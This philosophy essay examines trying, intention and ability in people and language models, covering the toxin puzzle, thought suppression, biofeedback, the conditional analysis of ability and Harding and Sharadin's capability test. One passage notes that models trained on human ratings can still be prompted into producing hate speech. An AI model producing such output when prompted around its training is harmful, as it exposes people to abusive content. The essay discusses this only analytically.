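That claim seems too strong if it covers indirect methods. The man could join an improvisation class, or go to parties with old friends who make him forget himself. He would be aiming at spontaneity when he enrolled, and would have stopped thinking about it by the time he achieved it. But he can't keep the aim in mind and watch his progress towards it while he is being spontaneous, whereas the woman looking for the hawk is more likely to succeed if she keeps her mind on what she is doing.

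Elster's examples include sleep as well as spontaneity. Experiments have tested whether trying to sleep keeps people awake, and the results are less clear-cut than his label suggests.

### Intending to drink a toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you will know whether you have the money hours before you would drink it.

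To work the payoffs through, suppose that you would give up $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. The four possible outcomes are then worth these amounts to you:

| | You drink | You do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

Whether or not you drink, you are a million dollars better off for having intended to. But by the afternoon the bank has either paid you or not, and in both cases you are $10,000 better off if you don't drink. You can work this out tonight. The best outcome is to intend to drink and then not do it, but someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink.

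The contract also rules out obvious workarounds, such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or paying a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink. Kavka imagines you at five to midnight, gritting your teeth and repeating that you will drink the toxin, but this doesn't seem to help.

You could easily drink from the vial, and the illness doesn't frighten you too much, since you would gladly put up with it for the money. Kavka's explanation is that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. You have a very good reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. If the billionaire paid people for drinking instead, you could form the intention at once.

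Alfred Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, questions whether reasons for acting are what is missing. His character Ted has an enemy, an evil genius, who makes him drink any nearby non-fatal liquid toxin unless Ted is going to drink it on purpose. When the billionaire makes Ted the offer, Ted reasons that he will end up drinking the toxin anyway, so he may as well intend to. He decides to stir it into a milk shake at 12:01 the next afternoon. He has no reason to drink it, but nothing to gain by changing his mind.

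If Ted really does form the intention, he does so without any reason to drink. The rest of us may then fail to form it because we believe we won't drink, a belief Ted doesn't share. According to *Intentions, action, and reasons* (Semerani, 2025), others have replied that a reason for being in a state, such as intending, isn't a real reason to intend anything. Anyone who gives this reply would have to explain what Ted is doing when he settles on the milk shake.

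Ted's case also challenges McGinn's claim that people can't try to do what they believe is unavoidable. For example, nobody can try to close an eyelid that she feels closing by reflex. Ted thinks he is bound to drink the toxin one way or another, but he can surely try to drink it with his milk shake. McGinn could reply that only the drinking is unavoidable, and that Ted is trying to drink the toxin at a certain time and in a certain way.

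The ordinary person in Kavka's story satisfies the object version of the endeavour condition, since she can drink the toxin by trying, but she still can't form the intention to drink it. So being able to pursue an act isn't enough to let someone intend it whenever intending it would bring a reward. A machine's inability to form an intention for a reward wouldn't be evidence that it lacks intentions, since people can't do that either.

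### Whether thinking is something people do

Galen Strawson thinks people do very little of their thinking on purpose, which goes beyond the claim that they can't choose their beliefs and sometimes can't choose their intentions. According to Seli (2017), in *Strawson’s Case for Mental Passivity*, he allows only two kinds of mental action, willing and preparing the mind to receive thoughts. On his view, even making up one's mind is something that happens to the thinker. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, quotes Strawson as saying that the move from practical reasoning to a choice feels to some people like an action but is "really just reflex", although a rational one.

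One argument for this view is that a person can't set out to think a particular thought without already having it in mind. Suppose a woman wants to recall the name of her first teacher, Harper. If she could set out to think "Harper", she would already have the name in mind and would have nothing left to recall. So she can only set herself to remember and then wait.

The argument depends on how we describe what a person is trying to do. Antonia Peacocke's *Mental Action* counts adding 67 and 78 as a mental action when someone does it intentionally. Someone doing this sum can't set out to think "145", for the reason Strawson gives, but she can set out to find the total. Similarly, a person can intentionally open a drawer to find out what is in it, even though she couldn't have intended to find the scissors that turn out to be there.

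Mele takes a position between these two. He thinks that trying to remember is an action and remembering is not, but that people can *bring it about* that they remember. If someone asks a man to name seven animals beginning with "g", the word "goat" just comes to him, but he keeps the search going, rejects "horse" and stops at seven. This is similar to how the woman gets herself to believe that the lights are on, except that he does it all in his head.

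Others extend mental action much further. Goldwasser (2024), in *A Powers Framework for Mental Action*, argues that remembering an episode from one's past is a kind of imagining, in which a person constructs a representation and selects what goes into it. The blog post *Mental actions* claims that each step in mind wandering is an action, although the whole episode usually has no goal, and that changes of subject result from unconscious decisions about where to direct attention. This stretches "action" far beyond what a person sets out to do. If unconscious selection were enough to make something an action, it would be hard to say why dreaming isn't one too.

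Mele's account fits the ordinary cases best. It explains why the man can search well or badly and stop when he likes, and why he can't guarantee that "giraffe" will come to him. Strawson is right that each word comes to mind unbidden. But when someone raises an arm, much of what happens, such as the signals in her nerves, is also beyond her direct control, and we don't conclude that she only prepares for her arm to go up. The dispute hardly affects the agent version, because even on Strawson's view people can prepare their minds by trying, and the agent version needs only one such capacity.

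### Trying not to think, and trying to sleep

The best-known experiment on self-defeating attempts appears in "Paradoxical effects of thought suppression", which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published in 1987. They asked college students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes. They told some of the students not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they mentioned it or thought of it. These students reported the bear more than once a minute on average. When they were then asked to think of the bear for another five minutes, they did so more often than students who had received that instruction at the start.

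Wegner later suggested an explanation. Someone suppressing a thought looks for other things to think about, but she also has to check that the thought hasn't returned, and she can't check without keeping track of what she is avoiding. The man at the party has a similar problem. In another experiment in the 1987 paper, the researchers gave students a single replacement, a red Volkswagen, to think about whenever the bear came to mind, and this reduced the later surge.

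Later work supports only part of this. A meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound after suppression, and Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) also found a rebound across 31 studies. But people thought more about the forbidden subject *while* suppressing it only if they had another demanding task to do at the same time. So trying not to think of a bear doesn't generally make an undistracted person think of it more straight away. Even in the original experiment, the students thought of a bear only once or twice a minute, and having a bell to ring probably reminded them of it.

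Sleep is a similar case. Ansfield, Wegner and Bowser (1996) told some good sleepers to fall asleep as fast as they could and others to do so whenever they liked. Some of each group listened to restful music and the rest to marches. People who tried to fall asleep quickly had more difficulty than those who didn't try when marches were playing, but trying seemed to help when the music was restful. If that is right, sleep is not essentially a by-product. Trying to sleep backfires in some conditions, and a person lying awake worrying is likely to be in them.

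Some therapists treat insomnia with paradoxical intention, a technique developed by the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl in which the patient goes to bed, turns out the light and gently tries to stay awake. Broomfield and Espie (2003) randomly assigned 34 people who had trouble falling asleep to 14 nights of this or to a control group. Those who tried to stay awake reported making less effort to sleep and feeling less anxious about it. Their own estimates leaned towards falling asleep sooner than the control group, but wrist-worn movement sensors did not show that they did.

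A meta-analysis by Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues (2022) covered ten trials with 384 patients. Patients who used paradoxical intention improved much more than those who received no active treatment, and somewhat more than those who received a different active treatment. Most of the trials were small, and insomnia studies often rely on patients' own reports of how they slept, which can improve just because the patients worry less.

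The patient who tries to stay awake because she hopes to fail is a real example of what Holguín and Lederman describe, someone who has a reason to try but no wish to succeed. A sceptic might say that she is only pretending to try, but the treatment is supposed to work by giving her something to do other than trying to sleep, and it is not obvious that pretending would do that.

### Learning to control something new

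Ludwig describes a man who tried to wiggle his ears but didn't know how to begin. Hieronymi mentions that her father could wiggle his, although she can move hers only with her hands. In 1901 the psychologist J. H. Bair reported that he had taught people to move their ears. He passed a current through the muscle behind the ear so that they could feel it contract. At first they could move the ear only while tensing the brow and jaw, but with practice they learned to move the ear by itself.

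John Basmajian took this further in a 1963 paper in *Science*. A motor unit is one nerve cell together with the muscle fibres it controls, and people ordinarily cannot tell which of their units are firing. Basmajian put fine electrodes into a muscle and let his subjects see and hear the activity of individual units. They learned to fire one unit while keeping its neighbours inactive, and some could make a single unit fire in rhythms like a drum roll.

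Feedback can also come from the brain. In a 2005 study, Christopher deCharms and colleagues showed people in a scanner the current level of activity in a brain region thought to help regulate pain. These participants learned to raise and lower the activity, and painful heat on the skin felt correspondingly stronger or weaker. Others practised without this information, or with information from a different brain region or somebody else's earlier scan, and did not gain the same control over their pain.

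The comparison groups matter because people can feel they have gained control when they have not. Schabus and colleagues (2017) gave 25 people with insomnia 12 sessions of training with feedback from their own brain waves and 12 sessions with sham feedback. They felt they slept better after both, but neither improved their sleep as measured by brain recordings. The genuine feedback also did not change the brain activity it was meant to train.

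Some of this learned control may be indirect. A person in deCharms's scanner might lower the activity by imagining that the heat is pleasant, just as Williams's man blushes by imagining an embarrassing scene. But training can gradually eliminate the separate step, the way practice lets a pianist play a chord without thinking about each finger.

A woman who learned to fire a single motor unit in Basmajian's laboratory could not have done it by trying a week earlier. So whether a capacity is "exercisable by endeavour" depends on who has it and when. People can also lose such capacities, as when a stroke leaves someone unable to lift an arm. Anyone who claims that AI systems can do nothing by trying therefore has to say which systems they mean and whether training could change the answer.

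Training can give someone a way to start doing a thing, as it did with the ears, but it can't put a nest in an empty hedge, and if Hieronymi is right, it can't turn believing into an action. The table classifies the main cases for most adults. "Direct" and "indirect" have the same senses as earlier, "learnable" means that some people have gained control through practice, and "self-defeating" means that the attempt tends to prevent the result.

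| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an arm | Direct | She simply raises it |
| Adding 67 and 78 | Direct; indirect for Strawson | She sets out to find the total, not to think "145" |
| Recalling a teacher's name | Disputed | She can search, but the name may not come |
| Seeing a nest in a hedge | Indirect | She can look, but there must be a nest |
| Believing that the lights are on | Indirect | She can turn them on |
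| Intending to drink the toxin | Indirect | She needs a reason to drink it, or a history like Ted's |
| Falling asleep | Indirect; sometimes self-defeating | Effort can backfire when her mind is busy |
| Not thinking of a white bear | Partly direct; partly self-defeating | She can hold it off for a time, but it tends to return |
| Being spontaneous | Self-defeating; indirect in advance | Watching for it prevents it |
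| Wiggling the ears | Learnable | Practice can isolate the muscle |
| Firing a single motor unit | Learnable | Feedback lets her tell which unit is active |

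## Ability as success when one tries, in people and language models

Someone has learned to wiggle her ears once they move when she tries to move them. This suggests a simple account of ability, which philosophers call the conditional analysis: a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the idea to David Hume. G. E. Moore's 1912 version used "choose" instead of "try", but critics pointed out that people do some things without first choosing to, and later defenders mostly settled on "try".

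Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, show the appeal of the analysis with the example of Susie, a small child who rarely hits the dartboard. She begs to take her parent's turn, saying she can hit the bullseye. She might hit it by luck, so she would be right if "can" meant only "might". We hesitate to agree with her, and the analysis explains why, since it is far from clear that she would hit it if she tried.

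Lucky successes complicate this. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, gives a plausible argument that a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke must have been able to hit it on that throw. *Ability and Possibility* objects to theories on which even an accidental performance proves an ability. The two views are easier to reconcile if "able" sometimes describes a single occasion and sometimes a standing power. *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, by Boylan and Schultheis, discusses the single-occasion use. "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" can imply that he lifted it, and they argue that it then presupposes that he tried. A capacity is a standing power, so one fluke is not enough to show that someone has it.

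### Where trying and ability come apart

Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1968. Larry has a phobia of red candy, and someone offers him a bowl of it. If he tried to take a piece, he would succeed, because his arm works and the bowl is within reach. But the phobia prevents him from trying, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

In other cases, a person is able to do something but fails when he tries. A skilled golfer misses an easy shot, although he was able to make it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would think about his breathing and disrupt it.

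Another difficulty is that the conditional can be true of a capacity that a person does not exercise *by* trying. A woman with good ears will hear the doorbell if she tries to, so the analysis correctly implies that she can hear it. But she would also hear it if she were trying to read. Similarly, she would digest her lunch if she tried to, but only because she would digest it whatever she tried.

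Opening a jar is an agentive ability, a power to act, while hearing and digesting are non-agentive abilities, powers to respond or undergo something. An agent can have both kinds, as the woman does when she has the agentive power to listen for the bell and the non-agentive power to hear it. We can't tell the two kinds apart by grammar, because English speakers use "able to" for both. Kittle collects examples in which the subject is not a person, such as enzymes that are not able to digest fibrous proteins and a particle detector that physicists hoped would be able to detect the Higgs boson. It is hard to say what it would mean for the detector to try.

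### A repair, and Kittle's objection

Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by allowing a person to try one thing and thereby do another. On their account, someone can do A if some action is "practically available" to her such that, if she tried to perform it, she would do A. The man can breathe normally because he could try to work on a paper, and he would then breathe normally without thinking about it. A gust of wind carried the golfer's ball away when he aimed to the left of a tree, but he was able to make the shot because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right.

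An action is usually practically available to a person if she could reasonably decide on it in order to do A or to avoid doing A. Normally, she must know that the action is a way of doing so. Suppose Lizzie will win a prize if she presses the right one of a hundred buttons, but she has no idea which one it is. She can press the seventh button, which happens to be the right one, but we would not ordinarily say that she is able to win the prize, because pressing that button is not available to her as a way of winning.

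On the repaired account, a person "cannot but" do something if she would do it whichever available action she tried. The woman who has just eaten lunch can digest it, and she also cannot but digest it. She can open a jar, but she can also leave it shut. Hearing the doorbell falls somewhere between, since she could put her fingers in her ears. Whether someone could avoid doing something is therefore a better guide to whether it is up to her than just whether she can do it.

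Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that taking the candy may not be practically available to Larry, because his phobia is so severe that we can't entertain the possibility of his trying. Kittle replies with a version of the story in which Larry doesn't know he has a phobia. He can think about the bowl and conclude that he would like a piece, but when the moment comes he is unable to try. In this version, taking the candy seems to be available to him, and he would succeed if he tried, so the repaired analysis wrongly says that he can take a piece.

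Kittle argues that the obvious remedy, requiring that Larry be able to try, makes the analysis viciously circular. Its defenders usually take trying to be acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the person succeeds. Asking whether Larry can try is then the same as asking whether he can act, which the analysis was supposed to explain. A version based on choosing would be less vulnerable to this objection, because choosing is only one kind of act and could be explained separately.

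Kearl and Wallace (2024) make a related criticism in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*. They say that conditional accounts take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, which people do without doing anything else first. They accept this in a theory of what sentences about ability mean, but not in an explanation of what ability is. That distinction seems fair. The repaired analysis can still help us sort out the abilities of someone we already know can act, but it is less useful when we don't know whether a machine can act.

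The one who tries may also be someone other than the thing that has the ability. Kittle reports that, for Mandelkern and his colleagues, a lift can carry three thousand pounds because an operator could load it and press a button. Kittle objects that an asteroid may be able to cause a mass extinction even if nobody could do anything to bring that about. But the lift is a natural comparison for a language model, since "It can write a sonnet" might mean only that a person who tries to get a sonnet out of it will succeed.

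### What "trying" means for a language model

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, is about what the model itself can do. Evaluators usually give a model a set of questions and count the correct answers. Harding and Sharadin point out that this can make a model seem more or less capable than it is. Their example is a test of whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have the ability but do badly because the room is dark. Or he may do well for the wrong reason, perhaps because he has memorised which vases are which, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition.

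Similar things happen with models. A 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues, which Harding and Sharadin cite, examined BERT, an early language model that scored well on deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

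To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. On their definition, a model is able to do A if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing A. "Trying" is their shorthand for the output having that explanation. They identify the model with the mathematical function alone, so the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each token.

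They propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer for "24 + 34" and the same answer for "23 plus 34". A model told to reply "57" to everything fails the first half of the test. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second half.

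The first half needs some care. If someone changes the question from 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, a model that adds should still answer 57. The change is still useful, because a model that was multiplying the numbers would change its answer from 782 to 792. Harding and Sharadin accept the general point that evaluators must look for changes that distinguish the task from others the model might be doing instead.

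The full evaluation has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and write many questions.
2. Run the model on them under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for being directed at the task.
4. Check whether, under at least one set of conditions, the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

Step 4 is to look for the conditions that suit the model best. Kittle gives a human parallel. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to heavy metal. Her failures when no music is playing don't show that she lacks the ability.

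Step 3 is riskier because it can discard real attempts. Someone who is bad at sums may answer 57 the first time and 67 when the question is reworded. She is trying both times, but the behavioural test would discard her answers because they vary with something irrelevant. If evaluators discard many unsteady attempts, they will overestimate what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also admit that in some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, and that behaviour alone cannot always show which explanation is best, so researchers may have to look inside the network.

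"Trying" in this sense does not imply an intention. Harding and Sharadin say their account does not depend on whether the condition should be called "trying", and they call language models non-agents for convenience while leaving open whether the models are agents. The test does not require evaluators to find an intention or another mental state, although some philosophers hold that explaining an output by its goal must ultimately refer to one. A coin-sorting machine would pass a similar test, because changing a coin's size would send it to a different tube, while changing only its date would not.

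Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to models trained further on human ratings of their replies. Such a model produces hate speech much less often, but the right prompt may still get it to do so. They say that the model has kept the ability and become less likely to try. If the training worked so well that no prompt could succeed, the model would be like Larry. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, even if it remained true that it would produce hate speech if it tried.

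For such cases they suggest borrowing the idea of practically available actions, and measuring an action's availability by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. This avoids Kittle's circle, because researchers can estimate that probability without deciding whether the model can act. But it replaces the question of whether a model can *try* with the question of how likely it is to produce certain text.

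Some later work on evaluation measures capability without mentioning trying. *Position* (2025) discusses theories from human testing. In these theories, a question like 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, and the chance of a correct answer depends on whether the test-taker has both skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as beyond a model's ability if the model fails all 128 attempts, since its true success rate is then probably below about 2.3%. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gives a model the correct results of the earlier steps in a problem and measures how often it gets the next step right. These methods can reveal a missing skill or an earlier mistake, but they count an answer to a different question as an ordinary failure. Harding and Sharadin's condition helps with such cases.

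### From 40% to 85%: a made-up example

Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 arithmetic problems correctly with a plain prompt. Engineers then train it lightly on a few hundred other problems, and it answers 85 of the original 100 correctly. The right conclusion depends on the 60 replies that were wrong at first. The table gives two possibilities, with invented figures. In both, every reply after the training is directed at the problem.

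| | Many replies off task at first | All replies on task at first |
|---|---|---|
| Replies directed at the problem, before training | 50 | 100 |
| Correct answers, before training | 40 | 40 |
| Success when "trying", before training | 80% | 40% |
| Success when "trying", after training | 85% | 85% |

In the first case, the model could already solve most of the problems it tried, and the training mainly made it try more often. An evaluator should still be cautious, because the 50 problems it tried may have been the easy ones. In the second case, the model was already trying and usually failing, so the training may have taught it something, unless a better prompt would have produced the same improvement.

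Harding and Sharadin count the model before training and the model after training as different models, so the 85% applies only to the trained model. But they say that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. This evidence can't be conclusive, since people also gain new abilities through training, sometimes quickly.

Before saying that the original model had not been trying, we would want evidence from its wrong replies, such as signs that it continued the exam paper with more questions or gave the same reply when someone changed the numbers. The case would be stronger if adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the score to about 85% without any change to the model's settings. Harding and Sharadin think that such examples can get a model to try the intended task, whereas asking it to write out its working makes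 it more likely to succeed when it does try. The engineers could also give the same light training to a model known to be bad at arithmetic. If its score hardly moved, the training probably hadn't taught the first model much arithmetic either.

Unreliability could also explain the low score. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that solves some problems every time and others never from a model that solves most problems on some attempts but none consistently. A score of 40% on 100 problems might mean that the model always solves the same 40, or that it solves each problem two times in five. We can't tell from either pattern alone whether the model was trying.

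The model wasn't trying, in the sense that its replies were directed at something else. It need not have held back any effort, whereas a teacher who says that a pupil wasn't trying usually means that he could have made an effort and didn't.

### Habits, intelligent capacities and a blended kind

Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish abilities by how agents acquire and use them. They borrow Gilbert Ryle's contrast between habits and intelligent capacities, or skills. Tying one's shoelaces is a habit, done much the same way each time. Mountaineering is a skill, because a climber has to adjust to loose rock or bad weather and keeps learning as she goes. People need practice to acquire and maintain both habits and skills, whereas a glass is fragile without any practice.

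Kasirzadeh and McGeer group older, rule-based AI programs with the glass. A chess program of this type may lose to the same strategy again and again without changing how it plays. But they credit systems that learn by reinforcement with abilities of their own, because these systems act, receive rewards or penalties, and adjust. The simpler ones have something like habits, and the more advanced ones something closer to skills.

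But these abilities differ from human ones. Engineers can copy them whole into another system, and they don't fade much without practice. The systems never get tired, but they adapt less well to new situations and may fail when conditions change in ways that would hardly trouble a person. Kasirzadeh and McGeer therefore say that truly intelligent artificial systems would have a third, "blended" kind of ability.

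This helpfully describes how such systems resemble and differ from people, but it does not establish that they try. Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as *intentionally* doing something close to the target and then adjusting in response to feedback. Their account of reinforcement learning supports the part about feedback, but it does not settle whether the system does anything intentionally. They also leave open whether advanced systems could respond to reasons or would only optimise for rewards.

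### Which comes first, ability or trying

The conditional analysis explains ability in terms of trying, while the endeavour condition makes trying depend on ability. On the agent version, a robot can try to open a jar only if it has some capacity that it can exercise by trying. On the conditional analysis, having that capacity means that the robot would succeed at something if it tried. So an engineer who wants to know whether the robot can try must first know what it would do if it tried, which she can't find out without knowing what would count as its trying. This circularity is separate from the one between trying and intention, and it would remain even if trying required no intention.

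The endeavour condition could be true even though it is circular. Similarly, every parent has a child and every child has a parent, but nobody could learn what a parent is from that alone. The circularity is a problem only for someone who wants to use the condition to find out whether a particular machine tries.

She could start by describing capacities without mentioning trying, perhaps in terms of success rates. But enzymes and particle detectors also have capacities in that sense, so she would need some way to pick out the capacities that matter, which "exercisable by trying" was supposed to do.

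Or she could start with trying, using a test like Harding and Sharadin's. Any language model that reliably adds when its output is directed at adding would then be a counterexample to premise 2 of the argument in Section 1, which says that present AI systems have no capacities exercisable by endeavour. Coin sorters would probably pass the test too, so the endeavour condition would exclude very little. A defender of premise 2 therefore needs a richer notion of trying, and has to explain it without first deciding what the machine is able to do.

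## Arguments that machines can do nothing by endeavour

Premise 2 is the claim that present AI systems cannot exercise any capacity by trying. Its defenders have to name something, beyond output directed at a task, that trying requires and machines lack.

Some people who argue that machines can do nothing by endeavour deny that a machine can do what a person does when she tries. Others grant that the machine does something purposeful, but say that the purpose belongs to the people who built it or use it. When a crane lifts a girder, only the operator has set out to lift it, however well the crane works. Someone who thinks of AI agents this way could watch an agent book a complicated journey without a mistake and see no reason to change her mind.

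### A first-person perspective

In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers cannot act. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reconstructs her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything that acts must be able to form intentions.
2. To form an intention is to think "I shall do A" and endorse the thought.
3. Only something with a first-person perspective can think this.
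4. Machines only apply rules to information, and no amount of information about oneself from the outside produces a first-person perspective.
5. So machines cannot act.

Step 2 comes from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. In support of step 3, Baker argues that no name or description can replace "I". Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius, not knowing that he is the killer. He could learn the killer's height and route without thinking "I did it". Baker believes a computer is always in this position with regard to itself.

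Baker says that machines "cannot try to avoid mistakes", because trying to avoid them involves intending to conform to a rule. Like Ludwig, she makes trying depend on intention, so she must establish that machines have no intentions before she can reach premise 2. Anyone she persuades of that does not need the endeavour condition to show that machines have no intentions.

Berkich thinks step 2 is too strict even for people. In his example, a caveman named Thog sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree" and endorse the thought, the tiger might catch him. Berkich prefers Davidson's theory, on which Thog climbs intentionally if a desire and a belief cause him to climb in the right way. Baker could answer that Thog must still believe that *he* will escape by climbing. Berkich replies that the belief only has to be about Thog, who need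 not think of himself as "I", and that a machine could represent itself in the same way without being self-conscious.

This reply is incomplete, because a belief about oneself isn't enough for action. Suppose Thog sees a reflection of a tiger creeping up on a man and doesn't realise that he is the man. His belief is about himself, but it won't make him climb the tree. For that, the belief has to be connected to his own legs, whether or not he has a concept of himself. Baker's later work allows for this by distinguishing a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and dogs also have. If a dog wants a bone and remembers where it is, she can find the spot relative to her own position and dig there without thinking about herself. Berkich suggests that Baker's distinction might make room for a minimal kind of machine agency.

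An AI agent could be in Oedipus's position. An engineer tells it that process 4127 is filling up a disk and asks it to fix the problem. The agent closes two other programs, looks up its own process number, finds that it is 4127, and stops writing to its log. Its behaviour depends on the difference between a fact about some process and a fact about itself, and the dog seems to need little more than that. This behaviour would not show that the agent is self-conscious, because a programmer could get the same result with one line of code that compares two numbers.

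Berkich also attacks step 4. He describes a wind-up toy car that takes plastic disks with notched edges, each disk sending the car along a different route. He accuses Baker of treating all programming as cutting notches. But a machine with sensors can gather information that its programmer never had, and programs can learn by trial and error or write other programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared routes themselves. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that computers can have beliefs and desires.

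A language model is even less like the toy car, because engineers train its settings rather than write them. But Baker can reply that sensor readings and training text are also information from outside, so more of them won't produce a first-person perspective either. Berkich claims instead that a machine can form intentions without such a perspective, so his case depends mainly on Thog.

### Goals of one's own

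In 1790 Immanuel Kant compared living things with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a broken watch doesn't repair itself. The parts of an organism do produce and repair one another. Some recent writers argue that only things with parts like these have goals of their own.

Jaeger (2023) argues from biology in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. A living cell makes proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane that controls what enters and leaves. This keeps conditions inside the cell right for making more of both. Jaeger calls this self-manufacture, and says it gives every organism a first goal, to go on living, which nobody assigned to it. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, and he thinks it can act only on behalf of a genuine agent, such as the person who programmed it.

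Jaeger applies this to everything that runs on a digital computer, including the software in robots. Engineers keep programs separate from the machinery so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the genes code for the enzymes that read and copy the genes. He accepts that a computer could simulate some of this, but doubts that a simulation would be an agent. He expects that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

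Jaeger is writing about agency, which he says requires no intention or even cognition, so a bacterium that swims towards food has it. His argument applies to trying only if whatever tries must be pursuing goals of its own in his sense, which is open to doubt. A removal man carrying a piano upstairs is certainly trying, though a customer gave him the goal. He may be doing it for wages he needs to live, but a hunger striker tries to keep refusing food despite her hunger. Jaeger says in a footnote on suicide that it takes considerable effort to overcome the instinct to survive, which suggests that people can try hard to do things that do not help to keep them alive.

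Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, have an answer to such cases. They think that people maintain an identity as well as a body, through a network of habits. Someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper, and the struggle helps to keep her a philosopher. The hunger striker may be preserving her identity as a campaigner at her body's expense. Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for agency and apply them to systems like ChatGPT:

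- **Individuality.** An agent produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. People build and maintain ChatGPT, and it is hard to say whether the system is the network, the text it is processing or the hardware.
- **Normativity.** Because an agent has to keep itself going, some things are good or bad for it, as sugar and poison are for a bacterium. Engineers decide what counts as an error when they train a model, and nothing is at stake for the model.
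- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of what it does. A patient benefits when a nurse turns him over in bed, but he isn't acting. A chatbot waits for a prompt and then responds.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. The third is whether a system can start and steer its own dealings with the world. The second concerns whose standards the system works to, and no improvement in performance would satisfy it. They call what a machine does an operation and what an agent does an action, and use "task" for anything that can be done either way. A machine could therefore perform any task that a person can, but only as an operation.

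One objection is that this makes life, or something very like it, a requirement by definition. If "agent" means a thing that maintains itself, then ChatGPT is obviously not an agent, but that doesn't tell us whether it can try to do anything in the ordinary sense of "try". Wong makes a related complaint in *Interrogating artificial agency*, that many theories of agency generalise from the inner workings of creatures that everyone accepts as agents. He calls this chauvinism towards certain architectures, and says that we need a reason to think that others could not support agency.

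Barandiaran and Almendros drew their conditions from an earlier review of definitions in robotics, psychology and philosophy, rather than simply choosing them to suit bacteria. Most of those definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself according to goals or norms. The disputed step is the further claim that the goals must come from the system's work of keeping itself in existence.

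Suppose surgeons gradually replace a woman's cells with parts that do the same jobs but can't make or repair one another, so technicians have to service her every night. She goes on doing the crossword, rubbing out wrong answers and swearing at the clues. It is hard to believe that at some point she stopped trying to solve it. A defender could say that her habits still maintain themselves even though her body doesn't. But then trying doesn't require a living body, and we would have to ask whether a machine could have such habits. Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule this out. They also say it would be difficult to deny that language models are agents on another approach, which defines the mind by how it processes information.

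### Practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguished good character from practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that machines cannot have practical wisdom. In one of their examples, a man promises to water his colleague's geraniums every day while the colleague is at a conference. He then gets a chance to see a band he has wanted to see all his life, but he would have to stay away overnight. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, but a wise adult can see that breaking this one may be forgivable.

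According to Groff and Symons, no rule gives the right answer in every such case except "do what a wise person would do", which doesn't help a programmer. A machine-learning system can extend the patterns in its training examples or follow rules, but it has no good way to rank principles that conflict. If engineers gave it examples of how to rank them, it might have to rank the lessons from those examples too. At best, they say, it could reach the moral level of a nice teenager.

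Groff and Symons are writing about virtue rather than trying. But nice teenagers try to do things all the time, so a machine that resembled one in every respect would refute premise 2. Groff and Symons don't commit themselves to the possibility of such a machine. They grant the teenage level only for the sake of argument, and the machine they imagine behaves well without having feelings. But if that machine couldn't try to keep a promise, its lack of wisdom wouldn't be the reason.

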